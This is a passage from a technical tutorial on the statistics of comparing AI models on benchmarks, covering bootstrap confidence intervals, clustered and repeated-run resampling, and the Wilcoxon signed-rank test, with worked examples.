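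With skewed data, the flip makes the basic interval less accurate than the percentile interval. If the differences have a long left tail, an accurate interval must extend further to the left, in case the sample has too few values from that tail. Hesterberg notes that this is counterintuitive, because the natural instinct is to discount extreme values. The percentile interval extends further to the left, though not far enough, while the basic interval extends further to the right.

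The size of the error follows from the Edgeworth correction in the previous section. Let κ = γ/(6√n), where γ is the skewness of the paired differences. To first order, an accurate interval for the mean is

D̄ + (s/√n) · [κ(2z² + 1) ± z]

with z = 1.96. The percentile interval has κ(z² − 1) in place of κ(2z² + 1), which is about a third of the needed shift. The t interval has no shift at all, and the basic interval has the percentile interval's shift in the wrong direction. Keeping the heavier tail below 3% took about 290γ² instances with the t interval. The same calculation gives about 130γ² for the percentile interval and 500γ² for the basic one. For a skewness of 2, that is roughly 500 and 2,000 instances.

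The **studentised interval**, or bootstrap-t, resamples the t statistic instead of the difference. For each resample it computes

t\* = (D̄\* − D̄) / SE\*

where SE\* is the standard error within that resample. It then uses the quantiles of t\* in place of the t table. With SE = s/√n, the interval runs from D̄ − t\*(0.975) · SE to D̄ − t\*(0.025) · SE. This replaces the assumption that the t statistic follows Student's distribution with an estimate of its actual distribution. It needs a standard error for every resample, which is easy for a mean. For a metric without a formula, the evaluator has to bootstrap each resample again, so 10,000 resamples with 200 inner resamples each require about two million evaluations of the metric.

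The **BCa interval**, short for bias-corrected and accelerated, reads percentiles of the original resampled differences but adjusts which ones. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, give the limit as

limit(α) = G⁻¹( Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z_α) / (1 − a(z₀ + z_α)) ) )

where G is the cumulative distribution of the resampled differences, Φ is that of the standard normal, and z_α is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper one. The bias correction z₀ is Φ⁻¹ of the share of resampled differences below D̄, which is zero if exactly half are. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. For a mean it is γ/(6√n), with γ taken from the sample. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentile interval.

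The usual formula for the bias correction z₀ counts only resamples whose difference is strictly below the observed difference D̄, so exact ties lower z₀. Many resamples often tie when scores are right-or-wrong. MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* describes a correction to the formula in its own software. A common solution is to count half of the ties.

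The theoretical case for the last two intervals is that their errors shrink faster as the number of instances, n, grows. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) describes the aim as improving on the standard intervals by an order of magnitude. The error is the difference between 2.5% and the actual probability that the interval misses the true value on one side. Making the benchmark four times as large halves an error proportional to 1/√n and cuts one proportional to 1/n to a quarter. The table shows the results for the twelve-instance example, with the t interval for comparison.

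| Interval | Error on each side | Twelve instances |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 1/√n | −0.20 to 0.16 |
| Percentile | 1/√n | −0.19 to 0.07 |
| Basic | 1/√n | −0.11 to 0.15 |
| Studentised | 1/n | about −1 to 0.09 |
| BCa | 1/n | −0.34 to 0.07 |

For the first three intervals, the errors on the two sides are roughly equal and opposite, so their total coverage also has an error of order 1/n. The studentised and BCa intervals are right about the direction of the difference more often, but their overall coverage is not necessarily closer to 95%. These orders describe what happens as n grows and don't guarantee anything for twelve instances. BCa, like the percentile interval, lacks the small-sample correction.

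### Why the twelve instances give such different intervals

The mean of a resample depends almost entirely on how many times the resample includes instance 12, where A scores 0.90 lower. The small gains on the other instances shift the mean by only about 0.01 in either direction from the values below.

| Copies of instance 12 | Share of resamples | Typical mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 38% | −0.02 |
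| 2 | 19% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 5.8% | −0.18 |
| 4 | 1.2% | −0.26 |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | −0.34 or lower |

Only 1.4% of resamples have four or more copies, so the 2.5th percentile falls among those with three, at −0.19. The 97.5th percentile falls among the resamples with none, at 0.07.

For BCa, about 46% of the resampled means are below −0.02, which gives z₀ ≈ −0.11, and the skewness of −2.95 gives a ≈ −0.14. These values move the lower limit from the 2.5th percentile to about the 0.12th, which is at −0.34, among the resamples with five copies of instance 12. The upper limit moves to about the 91st percentile but hardly changes in value, because that percentile is still among the resamples without instance 12.

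BCa's lower limit is more sensible than the percentile interval's, because a sample of twelve could easily contain too few large losses. But it is harder to compute precisely, because only about 12 of 10,000 resamples, or about one of 1,000, fall below the 0.12th percentile.

The studentised interval extends much further, to a lower limit near −1, which is nearly the worst result the scale permits. In the 35% of resamples without instance 12, the mean is 0.08 too high and the standard error is tiny, so t\* is around 9 and sometimes above 12. These large values widen the interval to allow for the possibility that the real sample's mean is also too high because it missed large losses. An interval this wide is not much use, but twelve instances with such a skewed distribution don't support a much stronger conclusion.

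All five intervals contain zero, so none of them shows that either model is better. They give different limits on how far A might be behind, and an evaluator who reported only the percentile interval would put the limit at 0.19.

### The bootstrap-shift test

The resamples used for a confidence interval are centred on the observed difference D̄, but a p-value has to be calculated as if the true difference were zero. The bootstrap-shift test therefore subtracts D̄ from every paired difference, so that the shifted differences average zero, and then resamples them. Chandrahas (2026) includes this test in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, and reports a separate bootstrap interval beside its p-value.

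A resampled mean of the shifted differences is just D̄\* − D̄, so the evaluator can use the resamples from the interval again. The two-sided p-value is

p = (1 + number of resamples with |D̄\* − D̄| ≥ |D̄|) / (B + 1)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the observed result as one of the resamples and prevents a p-value of zero. With B resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 resamples. For the twelve instances, p is about 0.6, compared with 0.81 from the t-test.

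This test goes with the basic interval, although evaluators sometimes pair it with the percentile interval. If it counts only resamples on one side, its p-value falls below 2.5% exactly when the basic interval excludes zero on that side. The test therefore shares the basic interval's weakness with skewed data, which is why Hesterberg advises against it.

It can go badly wrong. Suppose A scores 0.02 higher than B on 99 of 100 instances and 0.90 lower on the last one. The mean difference is 0.0108, the t-test gives p = 0.24, and the percentile interval runs from −0.008 to 0.020. The basic interval runs from 0.002 to 0.029 and excludes zero. After the shift, each gain is 0.0092, so no resampled mean can reach the observed 0.0108, and the one-sided p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. Doubling it, one way to get a two-sided value, gives 0.0002 with 10,000 resamples. The formula above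 gives about 0.08 because it also counts the 8% of resamples that contain the large loss at least three times, whose means are more than 0.0108 below zero.

Two versions of the same test, on the same data, therefore give p-values that differ by a factor of several hundred. The problem comes from the shift, which lowers the small gains but leaves the large loss just as rare, whereas a similar population with a mean of zero would more plausibly have more large losses. Hesterberg prefers bootstrap tilting, which keeps the observed values and changes their probabilities until the weighted mean is zero. In this example, tilting raises the probability of the loss from 1% to about 2.2%. Samples of 100 from the tilted population have a mean of at least 0.0108 about 36% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.36, which is little evidence for A. A simpler option is to reject zero when a BCa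 or studentised interval excludes it.

### What resampling makes possible

The bootstrap's biggest advantage is that it works directly on the metric, even when the metric is not an average of per-instance scores. For the pooled score of Shaik and colleagues, the bootstrap resamples whole queries and recomputes both the number of correct claims and the total number of claims. A resample that includes a 90-claim query three times has a larger denominator as well as a different numerator, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the mix of large and small queries. Resampling individual claims would miss this uncertainty, and a t-test on per-query scores would test the instance-averaged score instead of the pooled score.

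Some metrics have no per-instance score. Bestgen applied the procedure to systems that predict how strongly a tweet expresses an emotion, where the metric is the correlation between predictions and human ratings over the whole test set. A paired t-test or signed-rank test can't be used because there are no per-tweet differences in the metric, but the correlation is easy to recompute on each resample. Bestgen removed one component of a system and repeated the comparison with 20 different random splits of the data. The difference in correlation was significant in 7 of the 20 runs, so the results look contradictory if one reads only the p-values. The confidence intervals were more consistent. The estimated difference was never above 0.018 and no lower limit was above 0.007, so no run gave good evidence that the component helps by much.

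Another advantage of percentile and BCa intervals is that their limits stay within the metric's possible range, because each limit is a value the metric took on some resample. A normal-based interval for accuracy can extend above 100%, and so can basic and studentised intervals.

Percentile and BCa intervals also give equivalent answers on different scales. Hesterberg illustrates this with a study of blood pressure, in which 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure and 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure developed cardiovascular disease, a ratio of about 2.1. A normal-based interval with the bootstrap standard error runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the ratio for no difference. The same method applied to the logarithm of the ratio gives an interval that excludes 0, the log ratio for no difference. The percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70, and the logarithms of its endpoints are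 exactly the endpoints of the percentile interval for the log ratio. The same issue arises when evaluators compare two models' failure rates as a ratio. If the conclusion depends on the scale, they can choose the scale that gives the result they want.

The bootstrap works poorly when a metric depends on very few instances, and Hesterberg notes that it fails completely for a maximum. A model's worst score on a benchmark has the same problem. About 63% of resamples contain the worst instance and therefore have exactly the observed minimum. No resample can have a lower one, although a new benchmark might well contain a worse failure. The bootstrap works better for the median, but on a small benchmark the resampled medians fall on only a few observed scores.

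For a mean paired difference, which has a simple formula anyway, the main gain over the t interval is a better allowance for skewness.

### Losses that the sample has missed

A resample can contain only values from the original sample, so the bootstrap has the same problem with rare losses as the t interval. If a new sample from the twelve differences misses the −0.90, the percentile and BCa limits are averages of small gains and must lie above the true mean. Increasing B or adjusting the percentiles therefore cannot raise coverage above 65%, which is roughly the t interval's coverage.

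A larger benchmark can have the same problem if the large losses are rarer. Suppose that A scores 0.01 higher than B on 99% of instances because its answers are slightly more complete, but crashes on the other 1% and loses 0.99. The true mean difference is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

so the models are equally good on average. A sample of 100 instances misses every crash with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. All 100 differences are then 0.01, every resample is identical, and every bootstrap interval collapses to the single point 0.01, unless the software stops because a formula divides by zero. The evaluator would conclude that A is better, with no uncertainty at all.

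If the sample contains one crash, the percentile interval runs from −0.02 to 0.01 and correctly includes zero. So nearly all the intervals that wrongly exclude zero come from samples without a crash, and they all favour A. The coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval is about 63%, and that of the t interval is no higher.

Intervals based on resampling can't fix this, but a larger sample or outside knowledge helps. A benchmark needs about 3.7/p instances to have at most a 2.5% chance of missing a kind of instance that makes up a share p of the population. For a share of 1%, that is 370 instances. Useful outside knowledge includes the bounds of the score. For 100 differences that all equal 0.01, Gaffke's interval with bounds of −1 and 1 runs from −0.027 to 0.046, which includes zero.

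The example is artificial because it has only two possible differences. With more varied scores, the interval would not collapse to a point and might look normal, which makes the problem harder to notice. A histogram of the paired differences wouldn't reveal it either, because losses missing from the sample are also missing from the histogram. An evaluator who knows that agents occasionally crash on this kind of task has better evidence about the risk than the resamples provide.

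### Metrics without a finite variance

The bootstrap works for scores between 0 and 1 once the sample is large enough to contain the rare instances in about the right proportion. For some unbounded metrics, no sample is large enough. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, studied populations whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. The sample mean of such data, suitably scaled, still converges to a fixed distribution as n grows, but not a normal one. Athreya proved that the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge to any fixed distribution and remains random however large the sample is. Two evaluators with a million instances each could therefore get bootstrap distributions of quite different shapes.

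The reason is that the mean depends heavily on a few instances, as it did in the twelve-instance example. When the variance is finite, the largest instance matters less and less as n grows. When it is infinite, the largest instance remains comparable in size to the total variation of the sum. It appears in a resample zero, one, two or more times, in almost the same proportions as instance 12 did, and the resampled mean jumps by an amount that depends on how large that instance is in this particular sample. Knight (1989) gives another proof in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, and Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, shows that a small number of extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution in cases like these. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild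 version of the bootstrap of the mean requires finite variance to work for almost every sequence of samples.

In AI benchmarks, infinite variance is most likely to be a problem with speed-ups. If a metric divides an old running time by a new one, it has no upper limit, and a few tasks with a new running time near zero can give enormous values. The variance is technically finite, because clocks have limited resolution and programs take some minimum time, but a sample of a few hundred tasks can still behave as if it were infinite. Krishnamachari's simulated example of job scheduling avoids the problem by capping the job sizes, which would otherwise follow a distribution with infinite variance.

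One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m instances per resample, with m much smaller than n. Arcones notes that Athreya considered this correction. With n = 10,000 and m = 500, the largest instance appears in only about 5% of resamples, so it no longer dominates them, and each resample is more like a fresh sample of 500. For the method to work in theory, m must grow with n, but slowly enough that m/n approaches zero. The resampled spread then describes a benchmark of 500 tasks. With infinite variance, the factor that converts it to the spread for 10,000 tasks depends on how heavy the tail is and is not simply √(m/n). Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, add that such methods give much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap.

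Taking logarithms first is usually easier for speed-ups, because the logarithm of a heavy-tailed ratio often has a finite variance, and the ordinary bootstrap then works. This changes the estimand from the arithmetic mean speed-up to the geometric mean, which is probably the better summary for most comparisons of running times, since a twofold speed-up and a twofold slowdown cancel out.

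## Which unit to resample: instances, clusters or repeated runs

The t-test and the bootstrap, as described so far, treat instances as independent draws, but many benchmarks include related instances or repeated runs. Fifteen problems may come from the same template, and a model may answer each of them five times. An evaluator can resample templates, problems or answers, and the choice determines which sources of variation the interval reflects.

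| Unit redrawn | What changes from one draw to the next |
|---|---|
| Runs | The models' answers to the same instances |
| Instances | The instances, but not their sources |
| Sources, such as templates or passages | The sources and all their instances |
| Benchmarks, datasets or languages | The kind of task |

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation among the units being resampled, and some units vary far more than others. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on XQuAD, a multilingual question-answering benchmark, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap. Within one language, a model's score had an average standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 points between runs and 0.6 to 1.2 points between resampled test sets. Between languages, the standard deviation was 5 to 12 points. An interval made by resampling questions therefore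 gives very little information about how a model would score in a language outside the benchmark.

### What a shared source costs

Instances from the same source form a cluster, and their scores tend to be related. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters. If a cluster has m instances, each with variance σ², the sum of their scores has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Independent scores would give mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling:

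design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect ranges from 1, when the scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, to m, the number of instances in the cluster, when they all have the same score and the cluster provides only as much information as a single instance.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generates 2,250 engineering problems from 150 templates, 15 per template. If scores within a template correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 2,250 problems carry as much information as about 430 independent ones. A nominal 95% interval that ignored the templates would be too narrow by a factor of √5.2, or about 2.3, and would contain the true value only about 61% of the time. Generating more problems from the same templates would hardly help, because at this correlation 150 templates can never provide more information than 150/0.3 = 500 independent problems.

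Paraphrases, repeated answers and the steps of an agent's task also form clusters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of each question but resamples whole questions, so a set of 180 prompts counts as 30 units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every answer to them. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data as a separate unit would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

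For a comparison of two models, the relevant ρ is that of the paired differences. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the two models share, but the differences remain clustered if model A is better than B on some passages and worse on others. Their ρ can therefore be very different from the ρ of either model's scores, so evaluators should estimate it separately.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

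The clustered standard error allows for this correlation without requiring an estimate of ρ. For paired differences d with mean D̄, Miller gives

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − D̄) )² )

where c runs over clusters and i over the instances in a cluster. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the instances in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they move together, the sums are large and so is the standard error.

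Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each question in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is 9.3 for DROP. Its 9,622 questions therefore give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The reduction is much smaller for RACE-H, partly because it has only about three questions per passage.

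The cluster bootstrap follows the same algorithm as the ordinary one but draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps every instance in them.

Gull and colleagues use it for their intervals. To compare two models, they average the differences within each template and apply a sign-flip test to the 150 averages. The test randomly reverses the signs 100,000 times and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Each template has the same number of problems, so the choice of unit affects the scores' uncertainty but not the scores themselves.

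The eleven models form 55 pairs. When partly correct answers get half credit, the template-level test finds significant differences in 36 pairs after a correction for multiple testing. When they count as wrong, it finds 29. McNemar's test, which treats all 2,250 problems as independent, finds 45. It requires right-or-wrong verdicts, so 29 is the fairer figure to compare it with. Some of the 16 extra pairs may well differ, but the evidence for them depends on treating 15 versions of one problem as independent.

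### When there are few clusters

Both methods treat the number of clusters as the sample size, so they need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 and reports that nominal 5% tests have an error rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. With very few clusters, the clustered standard error can be smaller than the ordinary one by chance. If the twelve instances in the earlier example came, in order, from four passages with three instances each, the clustered standard error would be 0.062, compared with 0.081 without clustering. It would be smaller because the large loss would share its passage with two of the largest gains, which offset part of it.

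Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. Every test had 100 questions, but Qiu varied the number of templates they came from and repeated each design 1,000 times with a small mathematics model.

| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
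|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the score varied more than three times as much with 10 templates as with 100. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so ten versions of one problem give about as much information as 1.3 unrelated problems.

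The template bootstrap does much better, but its coverage is still too low with 10 templates. Qiu drew them separately from three difficulty levels, which left only three or four per level to resample. The same method was applied to repositories in subsets of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Its coverage was 91% with 40 tasks from eight repositories, 53% with 40 tasks from two, and zero with 40 tasks from one. Resampling a single repository always returns the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width.

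Qiu estimates ρ from other results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. With 10 templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the true 9.2. Coverage for average accuracy was 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs. For the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is right, coverage was only 76% with 10 templates. Fifteen source questions were too few to estimate ρ reliably for that metric.

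### How many sources an evaluation needs

The variance of a mean score has a separate part for each level of the data. With G sources, m instances per source and K runs per instance, it is approximately

σ²(sources)/G + σ²(instances)/(Gm) + σ²(runs)/(GmK)

More runs reduce only the last term, and more instances per source reduce the last two. Only more sources reduce all three.

Suppose a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. By Qiu's calculation, the design in the table that meets this target with the fewest templates has 50 templates with two problems each. If the team had only 20 templates, increasing the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

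Repositories matter much less than templates. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ is only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Evaluators can often get such estimates from published results. Results for ten other systems predicted the increase in standard deviation for a typical new system to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories, and results for three systems were nearly as accurate. The prediction has to correct for the small number of repositories in the benchmark, because the choice of repositories adds little variation when a subset includes most of them. Without that correction, the prediction was 25% to 35% too high.

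Even when ρ is high, evaluators should resample groups only if a new version of the benchmark would have different groups. Qiu divided the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test used all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. Problems within a group were equally similar in both cases. If every version of a benchmark would include algebra and geometry in the same proportions, an evaluator should keep those proportions fixed and resample within each subject.

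### Repeated runs of the same models

Wang separates the noise from the choice of questions, called data noise, from the noise in a model's answers to a fixed question, called prediction noise. For the paired difference on a random question x,

Var(A − B) = Var_x( E[A − B | x] ) + E_x( Var[A − B | x] )

The first term is the variance of the expected difference across questions, and the second is the average variance of the difference when both models answer the same question again. With N questions and K answers from each model to each question,

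SE² = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

so averaging over runs reduces only the prediction noise.

Wang measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The data ranged from about 1,000 answers per question on MATH-500 to one public answer per question on SWE-bench Verified, which is too few to separate the two kinds of noise. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. If it were exactly half, averaging four answers per question instead of one would cut the paired standard error by 37%, and averaging unlimited answers would cut it by 55%.

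The gains are larger for very similar models. In a comparison on SWE-bench Verified of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original value. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5.

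Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can't replace averaging over repeated runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. The lower temperature therefore left more data noise, which averaging can't reduce. Wang measured only right-or-wrong benchmarks and didn't adjust for clusters, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for graded scores or problems from templates.

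The standard way to analyse repeated runs is to average them within each instance first. Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, study systems that choose an algorithm for each problem. They average each problem's results over five random seeds, then run signed-rank tests and the bootstrap on the averages. On their smallest benchmark, counting each seed separately would have turned 133 observations into 665.

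A 2026 simulation by the job site Indeed shows that resampling the runs as well as the inputs overcorrects for the randomness of a model's answers. The simulation used 200 inputs, five runs per input and a model with a true accuracy of 70%. Some evaluators resample both because they worry that averaging the runs hides this randomness.

| What each resample draws | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
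| Inputs, with all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Inputs, then five runs within each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Inputs, with one random run each | 100% | 0.127 |

The averages for different inputs already differ partly because of random answers, so resampling the runs counts that noise twice. Taking the majority answer from the five runs was even worse. Its coverage was zero because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer, so the interval was centred on the wrong quantity. The simulation is less informative about the danger of treating runs as independent instances, because its ρ was only 0.025, which gives a design effect of just 1.1 for five runs. Indeed's estimates of ρ on a real benchmark ranged from about 0 to 0.9.

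The opposite mistake is to report only the spread of the total score across runs. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The spread across runs is zero, but on a new set of questions each count would typically change by about five, so a two-question lead is not evidence that one model is better.

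The prompt wording and the AI model that grades the answers also add noise, and most evaluations use only one of each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows by simulation that intervals which ignore these choices get less reliable as the number of instances grows. Suppose paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a change of prompt typically shifts the mean difference by 0.01. With 500 instances, a nominal 95% interval would contain the average over prompts about 88% of the time. With 10,000 instances, coverage would fall to about 43%, because the interval narrows while the error from the prompt stays the same size. Resampling can't reveal this error unless the evaluator has tried several prompts.

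### Whole datasets as single observations

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two learning algorithms, with one observation per dataset. The sample size is the number of datasets, usually well below 30, regardless of how many instances each contains. Demšar prefers the test to a t-test because scores on different datasets may not be comparable, normality is hard to check with so few observations, and one unusual dataset can dominate the average.

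In Demšar's example, a decision-tree algorithm with a tuned setting scores higher than the untuned version on 10 of 14 datasets, lower on two and the same on two. The signed-rank test rejects equality at the 5% level, and so does a t-test on the same 14 differences (p = 0.014). Demšar's advice about comparisons across datasets only weakly supports running the signed-rank test on the instances of a single benchmark, because those scores share a scale and often number in the hundreds. The two situations are the same only when each instance is itself a dataset, as in three of the five benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues use.

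A test over instances and a test over datasets can disagree because they account for different sources of variation. Two of the models that Sälevä and colleagues compared show this in six of the languages. One model leads by 8.8 points in Arabic, 5.2 in English, 16.5 in Greek and 20.4 in Hindi, but trails by 4.0 in Chinese and 6.4 in German. Each difference has a standard error between 0.9 and 1.7 points. The average lead is 6.7 points, with a standard error of at most 1.3, so it is clearly above zero for these six languages. With languages as the unit, the standard error is 4.4 points, and neither the t-test (p = 0.18) nor the signed-rank test (p = 0.22) finds a significant difference. The first model is better on average in these six languages, but such mixed results are weak evidence about other languages.

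The disagreement can also go the other way. One model could have a tiny, non-significant lead on each of 14 datasets, and the signed-rank test over datasets would still give p = 0.0001. With only five datasets, however, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so even a large lead on all five can't be significant at the 5% level.

The tests can also disagree because they weight datasets differently. A test that pools all instances gives a dataset with 10,000 instances about 60 times the weight of one with 164, while Demšar's test counts each dataset once. Counting each dataset once makes sense if each represents a different kind of task, but the result then depends on how benchmark builders divided the tasks. Three near-copies of one mathematics benchmark would count as three observations, even though they form a cluster, as three versions of one problem do.

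## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon published the signed-rank test in 1945 to simplify calculation before computers existed, according to Urbano (2026) in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*. Evaluators now usually choose it because benchmark scores are not normally distributed. Surveys that Urbano cites found the test in about 25% of papers at information-retrieval conferences and the t-test in about 65%.

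### From differences to ranks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the paired difference on each instance and drop any that are exactly zero.
2. Rank the remaining n differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W⁺, and those of the negative differences to get W⁻. Together they always make n(n + 1)/2.
4. Compare W⁺ with the values it would take if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

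In step 4, each rank r joins W⁺ with a probability of one half, so it contributes r/2 to the mean and r²/4 to the variance. Summing over the ranks from 1 to n gives

mean = n(n + 1)/4, variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

On a large benchmark, W⁺ is close to normal, so these two numbers are enough to compute an approximate p-value. A computer can find the exact p-value on a small benchmark by going through all 2ⁿ patterns of signs.

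In the twelve-instance example, A's eleven gains have ranks 1 to 11 and the loss of 0.90 has rank 12, so W⁺ is 66 and W⁻ is 12. Of the 4,096 sign patterns, 70 give a W⁻ of 12 or less and another 70 give a W⁺ of 12 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 140/4096 = 0.034. The normal approximation, with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 12.7, gives the same figure. The test is significant in favour of A, although B has the higher mean score.

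The loss would have rank 12 at any size above 0.11, so the signed-rank test's p-value would stay at 0.034. With a loss of 0.12, A would lead by 0.045 on average and the t-test result would also be significant (p = 0.026). With a loss of 0.90, B leads on average and the t-test's p-value is 0.81.

### A null hypothesis of symmetry

The p-value is exact if the paired difference D is distributed symmetrically about zero:

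P(D > x) = P(D < −x) for every x

In other words, either model is equally likely to lead by any given amount. Exchangeable models, such as two runs of the same model with different random seeds, always meet this condition, as the section on the t-test showed. Models that are not exchangeable can meet it too. For example, if A scores 0.5 on every instance, while B scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the other half, the differences are 0.5 and −0.5 equally often.

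Equal means do not guarantee symmetry. In the earlier crash example, where the true mean difference was zero, the t-test and the bootstrap wrongly favoured A mainly when the sample of 100 contained no crash. The signed-rank test favours A even when the sample contains one crash, because W⁺ is then 4,950 out of a possible 5,050, more than nine standard deviations above its null mean. The error gets worse with more instances, and Urbano's simulations show the same pattern with much milder skewness.

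In such a case, rejecting symmetry is correct, but few evaluators want to test that. Li and Johnson (2014) point out that statisticians use one name for two tests with the same statistic. One tests whether a distribution is symmetric, and the other tests the median of a distribution already known to be symmetric. An evaluator who takes a small p-value as evidence of a higher average assumes symmetry, usually without checking it.

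Textbook readers can easily miss the symmetry assumption. Urbano reviewed 25 textbooks and estimates that someone who relied on only one would have about a 50% chance of never reading about symmetry. Ten of the books have tables or decision trees for choosing a test, and most of these separate "parametric" from "non-parametric" methods. A score between 0 and 1 can't be normally distributed, so an evaluator who follows such a guide will choose the signed-rank test for almost any benchmark. The social norms study's reason for using the test fits this pattern. But whether the paired differences are symmetric doesn't depend on whether the scores are bounded or non-normal.

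*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, says that strict use of the signed-rank test would start with a test for symmetry, but follows common practice and omits this step. Including it wouldn't help much, because failing to reject symmetry does not prove it, as the tutorial notes, and on a small benchmark a symmetry test would miss most departures from symmetry, just as normality tests miss most departures from normality.

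### Counting signs, ranks or sizes

The sign test is even simpler. It counts how many instances each model wins and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. The sign-flip permutation test, which Gull and colleagues ran on template averages, uses the full sizes of the differences. Chandrahas's *evalci* library runs this test by trying every sign pattern when there are at most 12 instances and sampling patterns at random when there are more.

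All three tests use the same 4,096 sign patterns on the twelve instances. They differ only in how much each instance counts.

| Test | Weight of an instance | For A | For B | Patterns at least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 11 | 1 | 26 | 0.006 |
| Signed-rank | Its rank | 66 | 12 | 140 | 0.034 |
| Sign-flip | Its size | 0.66 | 0.90 | 4,096 | 1 |

The sign test gives the smallest p-value because it treats the loss of 0.90 the same as a loss of 0.01. The signed-rank test gives the loss of 0.90 twelve times the weight of the smallest gain, although the loss is ninety times as large.

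The sign-flip p-value is 1 because no other pattern of signs gives a total closer to zero than the observed one. The loss is larger than all eleven gains together, so its sign decides the sign of the total. The total is closest to zero when all the other differences oppose the loss, as they do here, and every other pattern gives a total of at least 0.24 in either direction. The mean of these twelve differences therefore gives no evidence of a gap between the models, but this doesn't show that they are equal.

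The sign-flip test also needs symmetry for its p-values to be exact, but on a large benchmark they are approximately correct without it. Flipping the signs produces sums with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the total of the squared differences. If the true mean is zero, this variance is close to the real variance of the sum, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the test behaves like the t-test. The Wilcoxon test loses this property because it ranks the differences first, so the sign-flip test is better for questions about means.

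### What the test detects on a large benchmark

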